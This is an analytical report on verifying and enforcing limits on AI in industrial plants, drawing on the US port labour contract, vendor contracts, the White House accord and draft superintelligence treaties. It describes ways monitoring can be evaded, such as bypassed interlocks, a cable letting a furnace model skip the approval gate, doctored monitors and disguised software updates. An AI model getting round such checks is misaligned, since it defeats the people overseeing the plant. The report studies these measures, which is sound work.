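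A hard-wired interlock shuts off a machine without relying on a computer. At the furnace with a fuel trip at 1,300 °C, inspectors could disconnect the model, feed the trip a false reading of 1,301 °C and see whether the fuel valve closed. They would also trace the wires to check that no computer could hold the valve open. Passing both checks would be good evidence that the safety function did not depend on a learned model. The checks would not detect unapproved changes between 1,250 and 1,299 °C, and each test would interrupt production.

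Maintenance staff sometimes have a good reason to bypass an interlock for an hour, but the bypass may stay in place afterwards, by mistake or on purpose. Inspectors could seal the interlock's cabinet. A seal can't keep anybody out, but a good one is hard to open and reclose without visible damage. Inspectors can photograph random scratches on the seal when they fit it, then compare them on the next visit to check that it is the same seal.

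Broken seals would be common even at plants that comply with the limits. If technicians had to open each of 600 gate cabinets once every five years for repairs, they would break 120 seals a year. The plant should report each opening in advance, or straight afterwards in an emergency, and inspectors should examine the gate before they fit a new seal. An unreported broken seal would be more suspicious, though a careless technician could still be the cause.

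Network monitors may work better in plants than in data centres. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap that captures all the traffic between AI chips would require changes to some of the most advanced networking hardware in the world. A furnace controller receives far less data, and many older industrial networks send commands without encryption. A cheap monitor could read a command such as "set furnace 2 to 1,265 °C" and compare it with the approval log. If the plant later encrypted its network, the monitor would need the key to read commands. Without it, the monitor could detect only that a message had passed.

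Power sensors would transfer poorly to industrial sites. A one-kilowatt computer accounts for 0.005% of the demand at a 20-megawatt smelter, so a meter on the smelter's main supply would not show whether an AI model controlling a furnace was running. Inspectors could put a meter on the computer itself, but only if they already knew where it was.

The host would reasonably worry that a foreign monitor was a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design, and that the host take some of the devices apart. If inspectors brought ten monitors, one of them doctored, and the smelter chose five to dismantle, there would be a 50% chance that the doctored one was among them. The smelter could also limit the other five to sending out a count of unapproved commands.

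## Contracts that already limit automation and AI

A labour contract already limits AI at container ports from Maine to Texas. It is between the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a dockworkers' union, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which bargains for shipping lines, terminal operators and port associations. The contract runs from October 2024 to September 2030. According to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*, it applies to 24,000 container workers at 14 ports.

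Dockworkers went on strike for three days in October 2024 before the two sides agreed on terms. In February 2025, nearly 99% of voting union members accepted the contract, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). The parties signed a Memorandum of Settlement on 11 March 2025 and filed it with the US government a week later (Federal Maritime Commission, *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*). USMX's *Master Contract* contains the full terms.

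### What employers may not do

| Subject | Limit until September 2030 | What employers may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals and container-handling equipment | No "fully-automated" terminals or equipment | Use semi-automated equipment after approval |
| Cranes that load and unload ships | No remote operation | Use cranes with an operator on the spot |
| New cranes that stack containers in the yard | A union operator must control cargo movements to and from ships and trucks, with at least one operator per crane while the terminal serves both | Let the operator work remotely, with software to help |
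| Clerical work | No automation, AI or quantum computing | Have union clerks use computers |

The contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", a definition that is easy to evade. If a crane stacked 100 containers by itself and asked a person to confirm one of them, the company running the terminal could argue that the crane was not fully automated. The rule on yard cranes is much easier to check. If ten new cranes are serving ships and trucks at the same time and only seven operators are on shift, the terminal is in breach.

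The ban on AI in clerical work covers planning as well as record-keeping. Port clerks record containers as they arrive and leave, track them around the yard, calculate storage charges and plan the order in which cranes load a ship. A model that planned the loading order would count as embedded AI under the invented agreement on 200 sites, because it would help decide what the cranes did next.

However, the contract doesn't define AI, and the clause is unclear about exceptions. It bans AI from clerical functions outright, then requires employers to tell a joint committee about any technology that affects clerks' work, including cameras that read container numbers. Many of these cameras use learned models. An employer could argue that the committee can approve them, while the union could reply that the ban has no exceptions.

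Clerks must also confirm every truck's details by eye as it enters or leaves, not from a recording. This rule is similar to the approval rule for furnace settings and has the same weakness. The contract sets no minimum time for each check, so a hurried clerk could approve trucks without really looking at them.

### Approval for each terminal

An employer that wants new technology has to follow these steps:

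1. Before buying anything, it writes to the local union and the two chairs of the New Technology Committee. The letter describes the technology, its effects on safety and productivity, and the jobs it would change. The employer also certifies that it has not yet bought the technology.
2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to agree on staffing and other protections. The employer may demonstrate the technology during this time.
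3. If they agree, the two chairs have up to 30 days to review the agreement. Otherwise, the full committee, with three members from each side, has 30 days to settle the remaining issues.
4. If the committee can't settle them, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days. The contract names two possible arbitrators, which saves time choosing one. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the arbitration, and the ruling is binding.

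A dispute that uses all the available time therefore takes about seven months, plus the arbitration. A minor change that doesn't affect jobs or working hours can skip the procedure if both chairs agree, and they have 15 days to answer.

The previous contract banned semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and worker protections, according to Fortune (2024). On that wording alone, the union could delay a machine indefinitely by refusing to agree. Now an arbitrator can settle the dispute. In exchange, the union hears about new technology earlier. Dennis Daggett, a senior ILA official, said one of the union's gains was being consulted before software or equipment is bought, Supply Chain Dive reported.

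Each agreement applies to a single port or terminal, so permission to use a crane in Savannah doesn't cover the same crane in Houston. Local unions can adapt the terms to their own docks, but an auditor has to know what each terminal agreed to. If the 200 sites worked this way, inspectors might need a separate set of rules for each one.

### Who does the checking

The ILA can request an audit of any technology that has been through the approval procedure. The audit must start within 60 days unless the committee's chairs agree to extend the deadline. The union and USMX jointly choose a third-party auditor, who must submit a written report within 30 days of finishing the audit. If the auditor finds a violation, the terminal operator must pay $10,000 a day. The union may also withhold workers from an operator that refuses to acknowledge a violation.

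The contract does not specify when the daily payments begin. Suppose a violation starts on the day the union requests an audit. The auditor begins 60 days later, spends ten days at the terminal and takes 30 more to write the report. If payments run from the start of the violation, the operator owes $1 million by the time the report is finished. If they run from the written notice of the violation, it owes nothing yet. A treaty with a daily penalty should specify when the penalty starts.

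The no-strike clause contains another ambiguity. It lists the paragraph that bans AI from clerical work as one that permits a stoppage, but that paragraph contains no such permission. The right to withhold labour is in an earlier paragraph on audits. The reference is probably a numbering mistake, but a union lawyer might use it to defend a strike over AI.

Three features make the contract unusually easy to check. Dockworkers are at the terminals every day, cranes are too big to hide, and the union benefits from reporting violations, because doing so protects its members' jobs and the $10,000 goes to a local fund that pays them extra wage benefits. A yard crane might need only a software change to run without its operator, but the operator would notice immediately that she had been replaced, so the short breakout time matters less.

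The union also has a reason to make false accusations, so a jointly chosen auditor is useful. Under a labour contract, the union can accept more automation in return for higher pay, because the limit exists to protect its members. A foreign government could not safely rely on a union to help verify a treaty limit, because the union might make the same bargain. In a country without independent unions, the foreign government would not have even this help.

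AI that plans work is harder to see than a crane, so the contract gives some senior clerks read-only access to the terminal operating system, the software that tracks containers and plans their movements. These clerks can see who entered or changed information, and they review major updates with managers before installation. If they find signs that something other than a clerk has done clerical work, the local union can request an audit.

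This arrangement is like letting inspectors read a smelter's approval log but not change the smelter's settings. But the clerks can't see cybersecurity updates or updates that leave the system's functions unchanged, and somebody has to decide which updates belong in those categories. If managers decided alone, they could replace a conventional planning program with a learned model and call the update routine.

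### Disputes at Mobile and Norfolk

The meaning of full automation was already in dispute under the previous contract. In June 2024, the ILA stopped national negotiations over an automatic gate that processed trucks at the Port of Mobile, Alabama (Transport Topics' *Dockworkers at Ports From Boston to Houston Halt Labor Talks*). The union accused the gate's operator, APM Terminals, of violating the contract. APM Terminals' parent company, Maersk, told Supply Chain Dive that it was in full compliance.

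According to FreightWaves' *Does the ILA have a point in objecting to automation?*, which cited the New York Times, union members at Mobile manually checked the gate's work. That would make the gate semi-automated, which the contract allowed if the technology committee approved it. Neither the union nor USMX told FreightWaves before publication whether the committee had done so. An outsider watching the gate could not have learned whether it broke the contract, because the answer was in the committee's records.

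The main known dispute under the current contract is at Norfolk, Virginia, over semi-automated cranes that move on rails. Virginia International Terminals, which runs the terminal, is a member of USMX and must follow the contract. The state's port authority, which controls Virginia International Terminals, is not a party to the contract. State law forbids state agencies from bargaining with unions.

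According to WHRO's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025), the union complained that nobody had consulted it about the cranes, and the operator replied that it couldn't comply because the port authority was buying and installing them. The union then sued the authority and its chief executive for interfering with the contract. The authority argued that it had no obligation to recognise a contract it hadn't signed.

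A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026, as Chirls reported in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*. The dismissal rested mainly on technical aspects of the filing, and the union may sue again. Chirls wrote that the judge acknowledged the union's account of the facts. This may not mean the judge found the account accurate, because judges who dismiss cases early usually assume the claimant's facts are true.

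The port has continued to modernise and reached a further milestone in November 2026 (Progressive Railroading's *Virginia port reaches terminal modernization milestone*). The contract clearly prohibited buying equipment before consulting the union, but it didn't stop the purchase because the buyer and the employer were different organisations. A treaty that put duties only on a plant's operator would have the same gap whenever another company owned the equipment.

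No arbitration award on technology under the new contract appears to be public. Arbitrators' decisions often stay private, so it is hard to tell whether the procedure has settled disputes privately or has rarely been used. Melissa Atkins, a labour lawyer, told Supply Chain Dive after the vote that disputes over automation and AI would continue.

### The employers' case against the limits

Port operators and shipping companies argue that US ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). Their strongest argument is that most ports have little room to expand, so they need to move more cargo through the space they already have. USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) presents new technology as the way to do it. The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations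 for Technology* reports that operators in New York and New Jersey, whose terminals had no automation, also called this a handicap to growth and efficiency.

Employers care about the rule of one operator per crane because it could be expensive. In the contract's last year, an experienced dockworker will earn $63 an hour, and employers will pay at least $19 an hour more towards benefits. If the rule applied for 4,000 hours a year, each operator's post would cost about $328,000 before overtime. A terminal where one person could safely supervise four cranes would therefore spend almost $1 million a year on three operators it didn't need. The 4,000 hours and the four cranes are illustrative figures.

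A comparison with Rotterdam or Singapore can't show how much of the difference comes from automation, since ports also differ in layout, hours and types of traffic. The contract also allows operators to use software to help stack containers closely. An appendix claims that people using it can work with two-inch gaps between stacks and match the precision of automation. It gives no measurements, and the employers' statements don't quantify the lost cargo either.

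Weaker contract limits may not bring much faster automation. On the West Coast, where dockworkers belong to a different union, an earlier agreement let employers introduce new technology without consulting them. Ports in California were the first to use driverless vehicles to move cargo, and Fortune reports that hundreds of jobs disappeared. But by May 2026, union pressure had slowed automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach to "a snail's pace", according to the Journal of Commerce (2026). People in the industry there thought a terminal needed the union's support for the port's governing commission to approve an automation project.

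### Contracts between plant owners and vendors

A plant owner who buys AI can also write limits into the contract with the vendor. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend several contract terms for products used in operational technology. The last column of this table is a judgement about how the owner could check each term.

| Term | What the vendor would provide | How the owner could check |
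|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Explicit details of every AI feature | With difficulty, since a hidden feature may never show itself |
| Software inventory | A list of the product's components, and where its AI models run | Compare the list with the files on the device |
| Notice of faults | A warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action | Hardly at all, since only the vendor knows what it has found |
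| Data policy | Rules on where the plant's data goes and whether the vendor may train models on it | Watch the data leaving the plant, but not what happens to it afterwards |
| Independence | A product that runs without a constant connection to the vendor | Disconnect it for a week |
| Off switch | Control for the owner over when AI features are on | Switch them off and keep the plant running |

The off switch is useful only if the plant can still operate without AI. The agencies also advise owners to keep a way of returning to conventional automation or manual control. A smelter could practise this once a year to check that the fallback works and that operators still know how to run the furnace.

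A software inventory may contain less than a buyer expects. Its minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software, so it might list a furnace model as just another component, with no information about the model's training data. The G7 countries have discussed adding details specific to AI.

None of these terms is compulsory. A national electricity company can probably insist on all of them, but a small smelter that buys an off-the-shelf product may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. For products that run in the cloud, the agencies also suggest clauses on audits and responsibility for security incidents. An owner with a right to audit its vendor could let inspectors use the results.

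These terms mainly give the owner more control over the AI and don't limit what the owner does with it. If a smelter's managers want a model to change furnace temperatures without approval, the vendor may be happy to supply one. The port contracts, by contrast, are with a union whose members would lose their jobs to automation. The two states in the invented agreement would therefore have to require certain terms in every vendor contract, such as a ban on supplying software that can bypass the gate between a model and the controllers.

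### Passing duties down a supply chain

A smelter may buy its control system from an installer, which buys software from a second company, which uses an AI model from a third. The smelter usually has a contract only with the installer. To bind the other two companies to a duty the installer has accepted, the smelter can include a flow-down clause in that contract. The clause requires the installer to put the same duty in its contract with the software company, and requires the software company to put it in its contract with the model's developer.

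The port contract includes a promise that sellers must pass on to buyers, although it concerns repairs instead of AI. Shipping lines that sell their chassis, the wheeled frames on which trucks carry containers, must make the buyer promise to keep using ILA members to maintain them until September 2030. A buyer that resells the chassis before then must put the same promise in the new sale contract. The original seller must show the union and USMX that its sale contract includes the promise, so they can check the wording of the first sale before any repair is due.

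Flow-down clauses fail easily because every supplier in the chain has to pass the duty on. If the installer and the software company each pass on a duty 90% of the time, the duty reaches the model's developer in only 81% of supply chains. An omission may stay hidden for years, because the smelter usually can't see contracts between its suppliers.

Even a complete chain can be hard to enforce, because a contract normally binds only the parties that sign it. Suppose the developer changes a model without the promised notice and the change damages a furnace. The smelter can sue the installer, the installer can sue the software company, and the software company can sue the developer. If the software company has gone bankrupt or its contract limits damages to $50,000, the developer may pay very little. Courts in some countries let an outsider enforce a promise made for its benefit, but the developer's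 contract would need to give the smelter that right clearly.

The chassis clause is meant to address this problem. In it, the buyer agrees in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm to both the seller and the ILA's members, and that a court may order the buyer to comply. This should make a court order easier to obtain, though the clause doesn't explicitly give the union the right to ask for one.

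A smelter could avoid the chain by signing a short agreement directly with the model's developer. That might be practical for one important model, but not for every component in a controller. A large buyer can also refuse to deal with firms that reject its terms. The ILA has a similar power over shipping lines, because it may refuse to handle the ships of any line that hasn't joined the contract. That gives lines outside the contract a strong commercial reason to join. At Norfolk, the union had no comparable agreement with the port authority and had to rely on a claim of interference.

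### "Should" and "shall" in the White House accord

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" is a much weaker agreement. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. It concerns the companies' own AI systems and sets no rules for factories or ports. According to an AFP report in The Standard, the accord is fewer than 400 words long, and its signatories support internal controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, measures to stop AI from hacking other systems unintentionally, and checks by internal teams and an outside auditor.

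A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States assessed the accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The committee reviews foreign investments for national security risks and can negotiate agreements that set conditions for the companies involved. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The table applies these four criteria to all three kinds of agreement. Of the judgements in the table, only the main criticisms of the accord are the former official's.

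| Test | Port contract | Vendor contract with the recommended terms | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective: would compliance reduce the problem? | Yes for jobs, though it allows much semi-automation | Yes for dependence on the vendor, but not for unapproved changes by the owner | Perhaps, if companies choose strong controls |
| Verifiable: can somebody establish the facts? | Usually for cranes, less easily for software | Yes for the off switch, hardly for notice of faults | Only partly, since the auditor has no agreed standard to apply |
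| Monitorable: can somebody keep watching? | Yes, by workers on every shift | Yes, by the owner's staff | Mostly by the companies themselves |
| Enforceable: can somebody act on a breach? | Yes, through arbitration, payments and withheld labour | Yes, in court, but mainly against the direct vendor | No stated way to hold a company liable |

The former official objects mainly to the accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A government lawyer would remove both words from one of the committee's agreements, because with them nobody could prove that a company had failed to comply. The accord uses "will" only in a promise to meet regularly about standards and best practices.

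Suppose a smelter's owners signed a statement that they believed models should not change furnace settings without approval. If the log then showed an unapproved change, the owners could truthfully reply that they still believed it. If they had instead agreed that no model shall change a setting without approval, the same log entry would be evidence of a breach.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that companies can't simply ignore such a code when calls for regulation are growing, but he also asked who would punish them if they did. Elon Musk of xAI called the arrangement "grading each other's homework". The signatories accept that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense, which would also be the time to replace "should" with "shall".

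Even a clause with "shall" can be too vague to check. The port contract provides that employers "shall protect" the workforce while improving safety, productivity and efficiency, but that promise is harder to audit than the number of operators per crane. The parties also reaffirm a commitment to develop "a verifiable system for auditing jobs created by technology", but they set no deadline and don't specify who will build it. The contract does require ports to report workers' hours and wages to a shared database, so an auditor could at least see whether paid hours fell after a new crane arrived.

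## What could follow a breach

A smelter's manager who considers letting a model skip the approval step can compare what the plant would gain with what it might lose. A penalty deters the manager only if:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the breach

If skipping approvals saves $100,000 and there is a one-in-four chance of being caught and penalized, the penalty has to exceed $400,000 to deter the breach. That chance depends on somebody proving the breach and collecting the penalty, so a reluctant court weakens deterrence as much as a poor inspection does. The calculation also assumes that the manager weighs the likely penalty against the savings. It is little help in predicting the behavior of a careless technician, or of a government that thinks it is about to lose a war.

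### A fine that costs less than the workers

Under the port contract between the dockworkers' union and the employers, a terminal operator that uses technology in violation of the rules must pay a fine of $10,000 a day. Running ten yard cranes for two eight-hour shifts a day takes 20 crane operators, whose wages would total $10,080 a day at the top rate of $63 an hour in the contract's last year. A terminal that ran those cranes without people could therefore pay the fine out of the wages it saved.

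According to USMX's text of the contract, employers contribute $19 an hour to benefits and up to $4 an hour to a retirement plan, in addition to wages.

| What one hour of work costs | Cost of an eight-hour shift | Shifts a day that would cover the fine |
|---|---|---|
| $54, the top wage from October 2026 | $432 | 24 |
| $63, the top wage from October 2029 | $504 | 20 |
| $82, with benefits added | $656 | 16 |
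| $86, with the retirement plan as well | $688 | 15 |

These numbers apply only if the operator is certain to pay the fine. If it thinks it has an even chance of persuading the auditor that the cranes are only semi-automated, the expected fine falls to $5,000 a day, which the wages for ten shifts at $63 an hour would cover.

The fine is also the same whether a terminal replaces five shifts a day or 60. A penalty for each shift would grow with the breach. The contract already has a similar penalty for repairs, under which a shipping line pays $1,000 for each badly damaged container it fails to repair, or $2,000 if the violation was wilful.

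If the daily fine begins only with the written notice of a violation, perhaps 100 days after the union requests an audit, an operator that replaced 20 shifts a day would have saved about $1 million by then. It could avoid the fine by switching the system off when the notice arrives.

### Damages, arbitration and stopped work

The calculation so far overstates the profit from cheating because it leaves out the price of the automated equipment, which may stand idle after a ruling. The union may also withhold workers from an operator that refuses to acknowledge a violation. The three-day strike of October 2024 raised shipping prices and left cargo backlogs at 36 ports, according to Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted Longshoremen USMX Reach Tentative Agreement on All Terms* (2025). A stoppage at a single terminal would do much less damage to trade, but if the terminal earned $500,000 a day (an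 illustrative figure), one idle day would cost it as much as 50 days of fines.

If AI took over a clerk's job, the union could also complain that the employer had given away its members' work. A joint committee hears such complaints, and if it deadlocks, an arbitrator decides. Either can award actual damages, which go to the workers or to a benefit fund at their port. An employer that has to pay back all the wages it saved gains nothing from the breach, so even a small extra penalty leaves it worse off. If it then misses the deadline to comply with the award, it owes another $10,000 for each day of delay.

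The operator may ask a federal court to overturn an arbitrator's award, but it has to comply in the meantime, and it pays the other side's legal fees if it loses. The union may not withhold workers during the case as long as the operator pays any daily damages it owes.

The contract also penalizes delay. If the local committee doesn't hear a grievance within 30 days, and nobody has agreed to an extension, the side that complained wins and the other side can't appeal. In urgent cases an arbitrator must open a hearing within 24 hours and normally rules when it ends. A treaty could copy the 30-day rule, so that an accused state couldn't gain time by ignoring letters.

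When an employer disobeys a final decision, the union may suspend its services until the employer fully complies. Suspension usually gives the offender a better reason to reform than cancelling the contract would. A smelter that cancels its agreement with a software vendor loses its leverage over the vendor and has to find new software. If it withholds payment until the vendor fixes the breach, it keeps both the leverage and the software.

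### Losing the right to sell

A manufacturer must show that its machines meet EU safety rules before selling them in the European Union. If a machine is dangerous, national authorities can order the manufacturer to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Each member state will set its own penalties for breaking the new Machinery Regulation.

The AI Act sets maximum fines for the whole EU. For a breach of most duties on high-risk AI, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. A maker with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. But those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so no European authority can yet use them to fine a company over a badly supervised furnace model. Machinery also no longer comes directly under them. The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million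 or 7% of turnover, are already in force, but they apply to banned practices such as social scoring.

The threat of losing market access can be more persuasive than a fine. Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests only after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, which it couldn't sell in the United States without approval. The same threat would work on a vendor that sells furnace software in many countries, but less well on the smelter, which sells copper and may not care whether its vendor can sell to anyone else.

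### Import bans that reverse the burden of proof

A country can also refuse a plant's products. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, the United States presumes that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, and bars them. It can also stop goods from other countries if their materials have a link to Xinjiang at any level of the supply chain, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing*. The presumption holds unless there is clear and convincing evidence that the goods involved no forced labour or that the law doesn't apply to them, according to US Customs and Border Protection's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Statistics*.

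Holland & Knight (2026) reported that CBP detained 17,651 shipments under this law between October 2024 and April 2026 and refused entry to 10,959 of them. The detained goods were worth $294.76 million, and electronics made up 61% of that. CBP had released the other 6,692 shipments or was still deciding, since those are the only other outcomes it reports.

Older figures are quite different. Troutman Pepper Locke's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) counted more than 18,000 shipments worth about $3.81 billion from June 2022 to early 2026, with only about 7,325 of them in fiscal year 2025. The average shipment is worth about $17,000 in the newer figures and $210,000 in the older ones. GHY's *CBP Revamps Forced Labor Website and Updates UFLPA Dashboard* notes that CBP's updated statistics count each import transaction separately. That could explain why the newer figures include more shipments,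 but counting this way wouldn't change the total value, so the two sets of figures can't safely be combined.

Neither set of statistics measures deterrence. The $295 million is less than 0.01% of the value of the goods the United States imported over those 19 months, but importers who changed suppliers to avoid trouble don't appear in the statistics.

An agreement on industrial AI could use a similar presumption. If a smelter refused to admit inspectors, the other state could presume that the smelter had broken the approval rule and stop its copper at the border until the importer produced the approval records. This would put the burden of proof on the side that can get the evidence, but it would be unfair to a small, honest smelter with poor records. A cheating smelter could also avoid the border stop, because copper from a furnace that a model ran without approval looks like any other copper.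 The smelter could sell it through a third country, where a trader might melt it together with metal from elsewhere.

Morgan Lewis' *Recent Trade Actions by US Government Signal Renewed Focus on Forced Labor* (2026) describes three legal bases for such bans, including the Xinjiang law. Another, the Tariff Act of 1930, lets CBP issue an order against specific imports. Holland & Knight counted four such orders in the first half of 2026, on goods that included coffee and copper. CBP modified an earlier order on palm oil after it decided that the producer had dealt with the problem. An AI agreement would need a similar way to ease a ban once the violator has fixed the problem, because a smelter that can't regain its market has no reason to remove a forbidden model.

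### Withholding chips, parts and updates

Export controls stop a plant from buying things it needs. The United States briefly applied them to the AI model Claude Fable 5. Their effect depends on what the plant already has. A smelter with 500 controllers that each last 20 years loses about 25 a year, so 50 spares would keep it running for about two years after its supplier stopped deliveries. An AI model whose licence must be renewed every 90 days would stop working within three months, while one stored at the plant without a licence check could run for years.

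A determined buyer can hold out against an export ban for a long time, as Russia's airlines have. The United States and the European Union banned exports of aircraft parts to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the airlines kept flying, partly by taking parts from grounded planes and buying others through third countries.

Withholding security updates is riskier than withholding parts. A plant that keeps running with a known flaw is easier to hack, and the hacker might then use its network to reach customers and suppliers who have done nothing wrong.

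A treaty could also use export controls against countries that never join. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, would normally forbid sales of AI chips to such countries. Those countries would also need the treaty agency's permission to buy non-AI chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. Chipmakers have used that technology since about 2011, so the rule could cover the processors in many newer factory controllers.

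### Switching off a plant from abroad

A vendor, or a state with the vendor's help, could disable a plant's AI or its equipment remotely. In 2022 Russian soldiers took farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and the dealer reportedly locked it remotely after it arrived in Chechnya. Unlike a tractor in a field, many industrial processes can't safely stop so suddenly.

An aluminium smelter keeps its metal molten with a constant electric current. In December 2016 the Portland smelter in Australia lost power for more than five hours, metal solidified in many of its cells, and the plant needed months to recover. A remote command that cut the power for the same length of time could do the same damage. Such a shutdown, used as a penalty, might cost far more than the breach was worth, and it would put workers beside equipment failing in unusual ways.

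Shutting down a power station after a breach could harm people who had no part in it. Grids keep reserves in case a large generator fails, but several failures at once can exceed them. When a British wind farm and a gas power station failed within moments of each other in August 2019, the network automatically disconnected about 1.1 million customers to protect the rest of the system. A switch that stopped every power station using a forbidden model could cause a much larger blackout.

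The switch would also be worth attacking. If, for illustration, the chance that a hacker, an angry employee or a government in a crisis would misuse it were 1% each year, the chance of at least one misuse over 20 years would be about 18%. One misuse could stop all 200 sites in the hypothetical agreement. The two states could require both governments to approve each use, but the accused government would refuse. In any case, few governments would let a rival control a switch that could shut down their smelters.

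Remote disabling also conflicts with a ban on vendors' remote access, which the parties might want, because the ban would remove the connection that carries the command to stop. A licence that expires needs no such connection, and the plant's operators know the date in advance, but a forgotten renewal could still stop a furnace at a bad moment.

### Disabling the model but not the plant

A safer penalty would take away the model and leave the furnace running. The gate between the model and the controllers would stop accepting the model's proposals. The controllers would keep the last approved settings, and operators would make any further changes themselves. The gate could require someone at the plant to type in a new code from the inspectors every 30 days. An attacker who blocked the code would make the smelter somewhat less efficient, but wouldn't freeze its metal.

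Suspending a site's use of an AI model is a penalty that is easy to match to the breach. Suppose skipping approvals saves a smelter $2,000 a day and it cheats for 90 days, gaining $180,000. The model is worth $20,000 a day to the smelter, and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it. To deter the cheating, the suspension would have to last more than 18 days, since the expected loss from an 18-day suspension (0.5 × 18 × $20,000) only equals the $180,000 gain.

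A smelter that regularly practises running without the model would be ready for a month of manual control, but a mine may have no fallback. If it runs 78 driverless trucks day and night and needs four drivers per truck to cover every shift, it would have to find 312 drivers, as well as trucks that still had controls in the cab. But a haul truck can finish its trip and park safely, so an orderly shutdown would be acceptable at many mines, although it would be a much harsher penalty than manual control at a smelter.

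### What the draft treaties would do

No court or customs officer can simply impose these penalties on a state. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement on superintelligence, which limits how much computing power developers may use for training, a state that suspects a breach writes to the other state and to the agreement's Executive Council. The accused state then has 36 hours to acknowledge the letter and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, think developments in software can spread too quickly for that.

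If the explanation isn't good enough, the council can ask for more documents or approve a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of AI chips, and military attacks on AI hardware.

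The draft makes protective actions a last resort. Except in emergencies, states would first try measures such as trade restrictions, freezing assets, refusing visas or appealing to the UN Security Council. A state that attacked would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It would have to limit harm to civilians where practical, and could not use the attack to take territory or replace a government. The other parties would agree in advance not to treat a measured action as aggression.

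A single state may take protective action on credible evidence, and the council reviews it afterwards. A state can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it must first surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other states may still act against it if it then tries to build superintelligence.

The drafts differ most over who judges. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree to every decision. Either could block a finding against itself, an inspection on its own territory, or a ruling that it had attacked someone without good reason. In the draft on the book's website, the council has the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and most of its decisions need only a majority. The United States or China could lose a vote, which makes the council a fairer judge but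 gives both countries a reason to stay out.

### Escalation, vetoes and countries outside

A state whose data centre has been bombed may retaliate regardless of what it signed, and a state outside the agreement is not bound by it. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves with or without a treaty, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make misuse less likely. They chose short deadlines partly so that states would wait for a ruling before attacking. They cite as precedents the reported American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

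None of those countries had nuclear weapons, so the precedents are weak evidence of what would happen if Washington and Beijing accused each other. The draft also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack that has occurred, and lawyers disagree about whether it permits a pre-emptive strike.

One objection is that great powers refuse to be judged. Scher and colleagues answer that an agreement has to accommodate the United States and China because it can't work without them. Each would run its own verification and receive everything that the agreement's technical body collected, so a veto could block an official verdict but not keep that evidence from the other side. In practice, each country would rely on the other's fear that a breach would restart the race, which may be the best that two nuclear powers can do.

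Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could attract nearly every other country to the proposed agreement by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions on those that refused. They admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme, and that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

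The case for using force depends on the claim that one superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone. A furnace model that skips an approval poses no comparable danger. For the 200 sites, only the milder steps would be proportionate, such as the letter, the deadline, the inspection and the trade restrictions.

### From a query to suspended trade

Suppose a sealed monitor at one smelter counts 14 changes to furnace settings that match no approval. The two states could respond as follows.

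| Day | Step | What happens in this case | What would end the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Query | The other state sends the times of the 14 changes | Matching approvals for all 14 |
| 5 | Explanation | A slow clock accounts for 11 changes, but three at night remain | A convincing reason for the other three |
| 7 | Inspection | Inspectors find a cable that lets the model bypass the gate | Evidence that a person made the changes |
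| 12 | Finding and fallback | A panel finds a breach, and the smelter removes the cable and runs without the model for 30 days | A clean inspection after the 30 days |
| 45 | Fine | The monitor counts six more unapproved changes, and the smelter's own government fines it | Payment, and 90 days without a breach |
| 75 | Suspended trade | The government has not collected the fine, so the other state stops buying the smelter's copper | Payment, a new inspection, and 90 days without a breach |

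The early steps require little of either state because many alarms will be false. The panel could have one member from each state and a third drawn by lot from a list the states agreed on in advance. If one state's member failed to appear, the other two could still decide.

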